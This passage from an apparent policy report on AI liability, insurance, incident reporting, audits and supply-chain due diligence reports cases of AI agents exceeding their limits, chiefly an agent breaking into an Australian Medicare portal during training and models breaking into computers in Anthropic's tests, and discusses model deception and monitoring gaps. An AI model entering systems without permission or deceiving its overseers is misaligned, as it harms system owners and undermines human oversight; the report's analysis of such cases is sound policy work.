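Many businesses assume their ordinary liability policy covers AI, but insurers have begun to exclude it. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability policy. A start-up may discover only after an injury that it has no cover if its insurer uses one of these exclusions.

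Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In April 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI system makes mistakes or performs worse than expected. Such policies can also improve safety if the insurer tests a system before covering it and charges more for a risky one.

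AI liability insurance is difficult to price because few AI injury claims have reached a judgment and models change faster than insurers can collect data on them. Many losses may also occur at once. Nurses at a hundred clinics will make different mistakes at different times, but if all the clinics use M's model, one bad update could injure patients at every clinic in the same week. Covering many of M's customers therefore spreads an insurer's risk less than the insurer might think.

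A voluntary market will also miss the companies that most need insurance, because a firm with €50,000 has little to lose from a €300,000 judgment. That is the main argument for making insurance compulsory. In 2020 the European Parliament recommended that operators of high-risk AI systems carry liability insurance and be strictly liable for up to €2 million when someone dies or is injured. That limit would have more than covered the patient's claim, if triage had been on the list of high-risk uses. The Commission did not adopt the idea. The Product Liability Directive does not make insurance compulsory either, but it requires the Commission to report on the availability of product liability insurance by December 2030.

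One drawback of compulsory cover is that insurers can effectively decide which start-ups may operate, by refusing to sell it or charging too much. Legislators could reduce that risk by requiring modest cover at first and limiting the requirement to uses that can cause serious injury. The Directive also allows special compensation schemes, preferably not publicly funded, which can help when the liable companies are insolvent.

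### The nuclear precedent

No developer could buy enough insurance to cover a trillion-euro catastrophe. The United States faced a smaller version of this problem in the 1950s, when insurers would not offer unlimited cover for nuclear power stations and suppliers feared that one faulty valve could ruin them. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957.

Under the act, the operator of a large reactor must now buy $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. With about 95 reactors, this provides about $16 billion, and the act caps the industry's liability at that amount. Congress has promised to consider further compensation if the money runs out.

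Under the act, other companies, such as a valve maker, can still be liable, but the operator's insurance pays on their behalf. Many other countries go further and make the operator the only company that victims can sue. In the most serious American accidents, operators also give up the defence that they took reasonable care. After the Three Mile Island accident, the insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

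A similar rule for AI would let victims claim from the developer without working out which company in the chain was at fault. Cristian Trout proposed one in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), with compulsory insurance. AI resembles nuclear power in combining a small chance of enormous harm with a long list of suppliers, and insurers in both industries need to know the most they could lose. A shared pool would also give each developer a financial interest in its competitors' safety, as it does for reactor operators.

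A nuclear reactor has one licensed operator, at a known address, who controls it every day. A hosted model is fairly similar, since the developer runs it and can switch it off. An open-weight model is different because thousands of people may run copies that the developer cannot see. Channelling all liability to the developer would make it pay for these users' conduct and give them less reason to be careful.

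The pool would be harder to fund as well. If each of the six companies that signed the Joint Commitment pledged what an operator pledges for one reactor, they would raise about $1 billion. They could afford much more, but there are too few of them to spread the cost as widely as reactor operators do. Courts would also have trouble deciding which accidents qualified. Investigators might argue for years over whether an AI model caused a power cut, whereas radiation leaves measurable traces and comes from few sources.

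The cap is the most controversial part of the act, since victims or taxpayers bear any losses above it. Critics call it a subsidy for nuclear power. A similar cap for AI would give developers less reason to prevent the largest disasters. The cap is easier to defend if developers get it only in exchange for strict liability, compulsory insurance and inspections.

Motor insurance is a better model than nuclear insurance for an injury like the patient's, because car accidents are frequent, involve moderate sums and can be the fault of many people. EU countries require drivers to carry insurance, let victims claim directly from the insurer, and maintain bodies that compensate people injured by uninsured or unidentified drivers. An equivalent fund for AI could pay the €250,000 that I cannot, and could help someone injured by an open-weight model that an anonymous hobbyist had altered. Its designers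 would have to decide who pays into it, because a developer that gives its model away collects no premium from the people who use it.

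## Public oversight: reports, audits and regulators

A lawsuit usually starts after somebody has been hurt. Developer M knew that its model underrated unusual infections before the patient in the clinic case typed anything, but nobody could have sued M at that point. A public authority with the right powers could have demanded M's test results and ordered it to warn start-up I.

Authorities can also deal with losses that are too small to sue over. Suppose the assistant sends 200,000 people a year to appointments they don't need, and each person pays €30. Together they lose €6 million, but hardly anyone would hire a lawyer to recover €30, and most would never learn that the advice was wrong. Authorities can also question a company that nobody has accused of anything.

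In 1984 Steven Shavell, whose analysis of accidents supports much of the case for strict liability, compared liability with regulation. He concluded that regulation works better when companies could not pay for all the harm they might cause or would probably escape a lawsuit, and that liability works better when companies know much more about the risk than officials do. All three conditions hold for AI, which is a reason to use both and to give officials ways to find out what companies know.

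### Who has to report an incident

The simplest way is to make companies report when something goes wrong. The table compares the main rules.

| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Mainly deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm; also a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger |
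| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Much the same | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The model's provider | Serious harm to people, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
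| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | The system's provider; deployers must alert the provider and the authority | The same | The national authority that supervises AI products | 15 days, or less for deaths and critical infrastructure |

Under the EU's rules, an injury to a single patient can count as a serious incident. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the two state laws mostly require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. Their exception for deceptive models is valuable because it lets officials learn of a danger before it hurts anyone. A federal draft from June 2026 did not require actual harm but left out deception.

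Aviation has a better system for reporting near misses. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. An AI scheme could copy this, though developers would also worry about what competitors and future claimants might learn from their reports.

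None of the AI laws in the table would have required anyone to report the patient's injury in 2026. M used too little computing power to train its model for California's act to apply, and stayed below the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk. If the assistant is a medical device, existing EU law requires company I to report a serious injury to a national authority within 15 days of learning about it, or within ten if the harm was unanticipated. Company I would first have to hear about the injury from clinic C, and could not include M's internal tests in its report because company I had never seen them.

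### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It had been researching health care costs, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). The agent used the public reporting interface to make the server run its instructions without an account or password. It reached four government systems in all.

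The Australian government says OpenAI's agent read non-public as well as public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI describes what the agent saw as aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said the agent wrote files to an internal server, but OpenAI has not confirmed this in its published account. Both the government and OpenAI say there is no evidence that the agent accessed anyone's personal records.

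OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. Albanese said this took "way too long" (Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI noticed the breach only in mid-August, when it reviewed earlier training and testing after the Hugging Face incident. It then waited about four weeks to tell the government because it wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account. It has since said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

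OpenAI sent its five-paragraph notice to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff read it the next day, told the national cybersecurity agency on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that official emails and texts show delays and worries in Canberra too.

It is hard to find a law that clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia anything. SB 53 applied to the company, but nobody had died or been injured, and a report under that law would have gone to California. Data breach laws usually require the breached organisation to report, since intruders are not expected to report themselves. That makes little sense when the intruder belongs to a known company that has discovered what happened and the victim has noticed nothing.

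A reporting deadline alone would not have solved the problem, because it would not have shortened the two months before OpenAI itself knew. If OpenAI had been required to report within 15 days of discovery, Australia would have heard around the end of August, about ten days sooner. A 72-hour deadline would have brought the report forward by more than three weeks.

Developers need to look for incidents as well as report them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found three break-ins by its models after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests. The search missed a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic discovered it in August, when staff assembling transcripts for the testing non-profit METR found a set that the search had left out. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases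 as serious.

A sensible rule would require any developer whose system enters someone else's computers without permission to tell the owner and the owner's national cybersecurity agency within 72 hours of finding out, even if no one was harmed. It should also require developers to keep and check the records that would reveal such an entry. Governments would have to name an office to receive these reports, so they don't end up in a general inbox.

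### What makes an auditor independent

From company reports, authorities learn only what the company has noticed and is willing to admit. An outside auditor can check these reports, but the value of its opinion depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays it, who decides what it examines and who sees the result.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. In a two-year experiment, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories responded by polluting less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the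 experiment does not show how much each change contributed to the improvement.

The September 2026 accord calls for an independent auditor but, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, does not say who qualifies, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. An audit firm could help design a developer's controls and then give a favourable opinion of them. It could also agree to leave out the most serious risks, and customers might mistake its narrow finding for approval of the whole system. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships, use defined criteria and submit to outside quality review. Desai's company sells AI audits and would probably benefit from such rules, but the omissions are plain from the accord's text.

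Another auditor argues similarly in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that rules also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. If developers can choose their own auditors and outsiders can't judge the work, a firm that asks fewer questions can charge less and win more business.

In early December the signatories agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors will therefore start work before the companies have to settle the standards, which could be useful if the auditors get to criticise the drafts. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

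### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the best example so far of what voluntary review can achieve. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, assessed the danger that misaligned models might cause catastrophic harm. Its argument rested partly on claims that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to be severely misaligned without anyone noticing.

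Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A simple pass verdict would have hidden the most important point, that this reassurance may not last as the models improve.

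Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not check whether it described the company's systems accurately. Even so, some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company commented.

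Anthropic has since offered better terms. On 15 October it announced that it would give six METR staff access to its internal tools and systems similar to its own risk team's, and that it would have no veto over METR's published risk analysis (春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

METR's evaluators had wider access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and saw extensive confidential material about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to tell readers when redactions mattered to its conclusions, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing but cannot judge it themselves.

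In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A developer should not decide alone whether its models have crossed such a threshold, because it has a commercial interest in the answer.

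A company can invite one evaluator and turn another away. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British institute for testing.

Even with better access, auditors would face scientific difficulties. Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether training has made it safer or merely taught it to pass. This objection applies less to simpler matters that auditors could usefully check now, such as whether a company kept its logs or whether a test machine could reach the internet.

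### Lessons from financial auditing

Investors faced a similar problem with company accounts. The American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after years of misleading accounts. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for consulting and other work, so Andersen risked losing a lot of income if it upset its client. In 2002, Congress banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors and created a public board to set standards and inspect audit firms.

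The company still pays its auditor under this system, and auditors still miss problems. EY approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years before Wirecard admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion probably did not exist. Checking a bank balance is easier than assessing how likely a model is to deceive its developer, because an accountant can ask the bank and a model's auditor has no equivalent source.

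| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who decides what it examines | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 accord | The developer | Presumably the developer | The developer, in practice | A committee of the board |
| METR's October 2026 review | Anthropic | METR relies on donations | The review covered one part of Anthropic's own report | The public, unless Anthropic objected |
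| American listed company's accounts | Independent directors | The company | Law and public auditing standards | The public, with a public board inspecting the auditor |
| Gujarat experiment | The researchers, at random | A central fund | Pollution rules | The environmental regulator |

Leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Rubio-Licht (2026) traces the idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them.

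FINRA's power comes from the law. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA and can overrule it. A voluntary association of AI companies could do little to a developer that failed its tests and left. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She would add measurement standards, a way to tell affected outsiders about failures, and a duty to fix them.

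Elon Musk has suggested that developers test one another's models. Competitors have the expertise, but each would have a reason to exaggerate a rival's faults, or to overlook them in the hope of similar treatment.

### Three bills in Congress

Three proposals in Congress would replace these voluntary arrangements. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares their main terms.

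| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Licensing | None | Approval before release | None, but models must meet government safety standards |
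| Strongest sanction | The government can block a dangerous model | The government can refuse approval | The commerce secretary can block a release or issue an emergency order to halt |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The choice between a licence and a power to block matters most when the regulator is slow or short of staff. If officials do nothing, a model that needs a licence stays off the market, but one they can only block is released. Licensing therefore makes companies wait when the regulator is underfunded, so they will press for a faster one. With only a power to block, the public faces the risk of harm from models the regulator did not review in time.

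Licensing a release would not have prevented the Medicare breach, though, because the agent was still in training or testing. The SAFE AI Act draft comes closer to covering such a case, since government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, and require meaningful human oversight of their development. Apart from the emergency powers, most of the draft would take effect only after 18 months, by which time the developers may have replaced their current models several times.

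Any of these schemes would need enough people to run it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposed federal framework. It suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors, because there are only about five leading developers. A rough calculation supports this. If five developers each release six models a year, and each review takes 20 specialists eight weeks, the regulator needs about 92 specialists. At $500,000 each, they would cost $46 million a year, which is little compared with what the companies spend. Federal pay rules normally keep salaries far below that level, so Congress would have to make an exception.

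Supporters of private assessors think the assessors could adapt faster than officials. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes the idea, argues for a competitive market of verifiers who answer for real-world outcomes. Competition would help if verifiers were held accountable for their mistakes, but it would hurt if developers could choose a lenient one. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) wrote in August that the original FRONTIER Act lacked truly independent verification and a requirement for records made at the time of the events, without which oversight starts too late.

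Proposals in Congress have quickly moved away from overriding state AI laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the June draft of that act could override state laws on frontier developers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its override of state laws. The first FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would have overridden only new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to FAI's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. The three current proposals would leave stronger state laws in place.

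A coalition of advocacy groups asked for this in a September letter to senators, published by one of its members, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI (2026)). The letter also called for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. A state can act while Congress is deadlocked, and state officials can keep investigating a company if a federal regulator loses interest, though companies can fairly object that 50 sets of rules would be expensive to follow. All three proposals will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first.

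### What the EU's AI Office can enforce

The European Union already has a regulator with most of these powers. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk. If necessary, the Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

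Before August the Office mostly did preparatory work. It oversaw the code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign, and helped write guidelines on who counts as a provider. The code commits developers of the most capable models to outside evaluation, with exceptions such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when no qualified evaluator is available. A developer that does not sign must show that it complies in another way.

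The press had reported no fine on a model developer by early December, which is unsurprising after four months. The Commission opened a case against the social network X under the EU's Digital Services Act in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. If AI cases take as long, the first contested decision may not come before 2028. Developers that want to keep selling in Europe still have a reason to answer the Office's questions before then.

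### Whistleblowers

Regulators may never know what to ask a company unless someone inside it tells them. Until 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. OpenAI dropped the practice after the press reported it.

SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers from retaliation when they report dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and keep the person who made the report informed. The protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It applies only if the danger comes from a catastrophic risk or the employee has reason to think the company has broken the act. An engineer at M who reported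 the weakness with infections would have to rely on California's general employment law.

The same engineer would be better protected in the EU. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors, former staff and people who work for suppliers. If M broke its duty to explain the model's limitations by staying silent, the engineer could report it through a confidential channel that the AI Office opened in November 2025. The whistleblower rules already covered product safety and public health, so they may also protect a tester at I or a nurse at C.

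This protection is only partial in practice. Whistleblowers who win a case may still struggle to find another job in an industry with few large employers, and an anonymous report about a project with six staff can be easy to trace to its author. Whistleblowers can also be wrong or see only part of the story, so an authority should investigate before it acts, but this does not justify letting the company punish them.

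### Capture, secrecy and expertise

Regulatory capture is when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Critics saw a warning sign of it in October, when the press published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are now.

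Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had supported SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version than California passed. Mowshowitz (2026) reprints the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* and reports that Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the draft bill better. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than FRONTIER in some ways and weaker in others. But a law should not depend on how public-spirited one company is. Legislators need developers' knowledge, and they can use it more safely if developers submit their proposals openly and other experts can respond.

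Secrecy makes regulatory capture harder to detect. The federal government has not made public the framework it uses to review new models before release. In a letter to President Trump, ARI (2026) and groups ranging from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could favour them over smaller and open-source developers. They accepted that the government might withhold some parts for national security. Similarly, California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only an anonymised yearly summary.

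Some secrecy is justified. A detailed account of how an agent broke into a server could help criminals repeat it, and companies will share less if their competitors can read everything. But the public does not need the technical details to know which company reported an incident, how long it took and what the authority ordered it to do. Regulators could usefully adopt METR's practice of disclosing which conclusions depend on redacted evidence.

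Lack of expertise is a more serious problem, because officials who don't understand a technology may leave its makers to approve their own products. The American aviation regulator had delegated much of the safety certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own staff before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Britain has shown that a government can hire capable AI researchers, and its AI Security Institute tests leading models. Hiring experts does not guarantee safe testing, however, and in 2026 the institute had to report that a Claude model had misbehaved during the institute's cybersecurity tests. An EU panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, which lets the Office use specialists it could not afford to employ full time.

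### How far oversight reaches along the chain

Most of these instruments cover only the developer. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an emerging consensus on regulating frontier models by having developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. The state laws on incidents, the September accord and METR's reviews also focus on a few large developers. An auditor could approve all of M's controls without learning that I had told the model to ask few questions, or that C's nurses let the advice go out unread.

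The EU goes further, because national authorities will supervise high-risk systems and the organisations that use them. If an authority cannot finish investigating I's assistant because M refuses to hand over information about its model, the authority can ask the AI Office, which can compel M to provide it. If I thinks M has broken its duties, it can also complain to the AI Office directly. A small company that depends on M might hesitate to complain, but a complaint would cost far less than a lawsuit.

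In most countries, health inspectorates already regulate clinics like C and can examine how they look after patients. Without any knowledge of machine learning, an inspector could have compared the nurses' rota with the number of messages the assistant sent on busy evenings and seen that nobody could have read them all. But the inspector would have needed M's tests to find out why the advice was wrong, and few health inspectorates have the power to demand them from a software developer that doesn't treat patients.

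## Due diligence: a company's duty to check its suppliers and customers

An inspector who visits clinic C can check its nurses' rota but has no reason to ask how developer M treats the people who label its training data or what M's other customers do with its model. Human rights due diligence makes M responsible for finding out about both.

This idea of due diligence comes from the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist, drafted the principles, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011. Ruggie used "due diligence" to mean looking for risks to people, whereas lawyers for a company buying another use it to mean looking for risks to the buyer. Under the principles, a company should find out whom its business harms or might harm, act on what it finds, track whether the action works, and report on it publicly. The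 harm it looks for should include harm done by the companies it deals with.

The engineers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed mostly thought preventing harm was the job of someone else in the chain. The Principles make it part of every company's job, but they are not a treaty and no court enforces them directly.

### Causing, contributing and being linked

What a company should do depends on how it is connected with the harm.

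| Connection | Example from the clinic case | What the company should do | Must it help to put the harm right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | C sends out dangerous advice that no nurse has read | Stop, and prevent a repeat | Yes |
| It contributes to the harm | M keeps quiet about its model's weakness with infections | End its own contribution, and use its influence to reduce whatever harm remains | Yes |
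| Its products, services or business relationships link it directly to the harm | A cloud company runs M's model and knows nothing of the weakness | Use its influence on the companies responsible, and consider leaving if that fails | No, though it may choose to |

The Principles call this influence "leverage". M has plenty of leverage over start-up I because it can suspend I's account. A company with little leverage should try to get more, for instance by acting together with other customers. Before ending a relationship, it should consider whether doing so would hurt the people it is trying to protect.

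Companies have an interest in being "linked" to a harm rather than "contributing" to it. In 2017 the UN's human rights office advised, in a dispute about banks, that a lender can go from being linked to contributing if it knows about a client's abuses and takes no effective action for long enough. By the same reasoning, the cloud company could not remain merely linked if it had seen M's test results and carried on as before.

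### The moderators in Nairobi

The best-documented case involving a supplier concerns Sama, an outsourcing company that moderated Facebook posts for Meta in Nairobi and later labelled data for Meta's AI. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued both companies in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, irregular pay and inadequate mental health support. More than 180 other moderators sued in March 2023, after the moderation hub closed. According to a history of the Kenyan suits by Nothias, a New York University scholar, the moderators alleged that Meta had told its new contractor, Majorel, not to hire them.

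Some of the moderators said they had watched horrific material for eight hours a day for about $414 a month (ABC News, *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*). A psychiatrist diagnosed more than 140 of the moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions, according to reports filed in court (Stockwell, 2024, *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*).

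Meta argued that it was not based in Kenya and had not employed the moderators. In an interim ruling in 2023, a judge held that Meta was their "true employer", partly because they used Meta's own software for the work. The court also ordered psychological care for them. Mediation failed later that year, and another judge refused to hold Meta in contempt. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed both cases to proceed. Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reports that the employment court has since ordered a Meta director to answer questions about her sworn statement, which the moderators call misleading. By early December 2026, four and a half years after Motaung sued, the press had reported no final judgment.

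Sama has said that it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support. Meta told the Associated Press (2026) that its contractors must pay above the industry standard and provide trained counsellors on site. Such requirements are a reasonable start, but due diligence also means checking whether the contractor complies and is paid enough to do so.

The labelling work has also led to complaints. In 2023, Kenyans who had labelled disturbing material for ChatGPT's safety training petitioned parliament to investigate OpenAI and Sama. OpenAI acknowledged that this was "challenging work" (ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition*). No outcome of the petition has been reported. In February 2026, two Swedish newspapers revealed that Sama's workers saw users' intimate moments while labelling footage from Meta's smart glasses to train its AI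 (TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta's AI glasses*). Kenya's data protection commissioner confirmed on 31 March that an investigation was under way (HapaKenya, 2026), but has not announced a result.

In April Meta ended a large contract with Sama, which gave notice to 1,108 workers. Nobody has shown that the revelations were the reason. But when a company leaves a supplier after bad publicity, it may protect its reputation while the workers who were harmed also lose their income. The Principles therefore tell companies to consider the effects of leaving. In November the Kenyan group The Oversight Lab called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing, arguing that the present model leaves workers to seek redress from a contractor while the company that benefits stays uninvolved (Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*).

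Some data workers have had more success with ordinary wage claims. A California court has given preliminary approval to a $12.5 million settlement for people who labelled data for Scale AI, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, a blog post by the law firm King & Siegel. The workers said Scale had wrongly treated them as independent contractors, and Scale disputed their claims. The settlement covers unpaid wages, and workers who say the material they worked with injured them have had to sue separately.

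### When the customer does the harm

In August 2025 the *Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Sources in the unit told the reporters that the archive had helped officers prepare air strikes in Gaza. Microsoft had said in May that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people there. After the report, it hired outside lawyers for a second review, and in September it cut off some of the cloud storage and AI services it supplied to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

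Microsoft's response shows that a cloud company can have leverage over a government and can use it without reading a customer's files, since its reviewers relied on the company's own business records. The case is a weaker example of due diligence, because journalists found the problem, which the company's first review had missed. A military intelligence agency fighting a war is about the easiest customer to identify as high-risk. Microsoft's leverage was also limited. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had quickly moved the data and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

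On these facts, Microsoft was at least linked to the harm. A second Kenyan case against Meta tests when a company goes beyond being linked to harm and contributes to it. In 2021, Facebook posts identified Meareg Amare, an Ethiopian chemistry professor, as Tigrayan and accused him of links to a rebel party. Three weeks after the first post, gunmen killed him outside his home. The professor's son and two other petitioners allege that Meta's algorithms amplified hateful posts during the war in Tigray (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*).

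Meta would look much like a cloud company if it had only stored the posts, but "contributing" better describes its role if its recommendation system spread them to people who would not otherwise have seen them. The petitioners want a $1.6 billion fund for victims. In April 2025 the High Court rejected Meta's argument that Kenyan courts could not hear the case. The case was due back in the High Court on 12 November 2026.

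### The OECD's guidance for AI companies

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has applied these ideas to AI. Its committees approved the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* on 26 January 2026 (OECD, 2026), and it published the text on 19 February. The guidance explains how companies that develop or use AI can follow the OECD's existing guidelines for multinational enterprises, which already distinguish between causing harm, contributing to it and being linked to it. The guidance covers everything a company does, including how it buys data, whereas the AI Act's duties are tied to a particular model or system.

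The guidance is voluntary, but about 50 governments have promised to run "national contact points", where anyone can complain that a multinational has ignored the OECD's guidelines. A contact point can offer mediation and publish its conclusions, but it cannot order a company to attend or pay. In Bovens's terms, companies face a forum that can impose only weak consequences.

OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups that lobbied for a stronger text, calls the guidance useful but says it fails to identify many of AI's risks to people and the environment. A company that wants to do little can more easily overlook an unlisted risk.

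### France's vigilance law

In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of whom made clothes for Western brands. Auditors had inspected at least one of its factories the year before, but had not checked whether the building was structurally sound. The disaster helped persuade France to make due diligence compulsory for large companies in 2017.

France's duty of vigilance law applies to French companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, counting subsidiaries. Each must publish and carry out a "vigilance plan". The plan covers serious harm to human rights, health, safety and the environment by the company itself, its subsidiaries, and the suppliers and subcontractors with which it has an established relationship. It must contain a ranked map of the risks, regular assessments of those other companies, measures to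 prevent harm, a channel for warnings, and a way to check whether the measures work.

Anyone with a legitimate interest can give the company formal notice to comply and, if it still hasn't complied after three months, ask a court to order it to do so. The company must also compensate people for any harm that a proper plan would have prevented. Parliament wanted fines as well, but France's Constitutional Council struck them out because the duties were too vague to justify a punishment.

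The law does not cover Meta, which is not a French company. It may still cover some of the same outsourced work, because the French outsourcing company Teleperformance bought Majorel in 2023. If so, the contractor would have a legal duty of vigilance towards moderators in Nairobi, but the American platform that set the work would not.

### Only paperwork?

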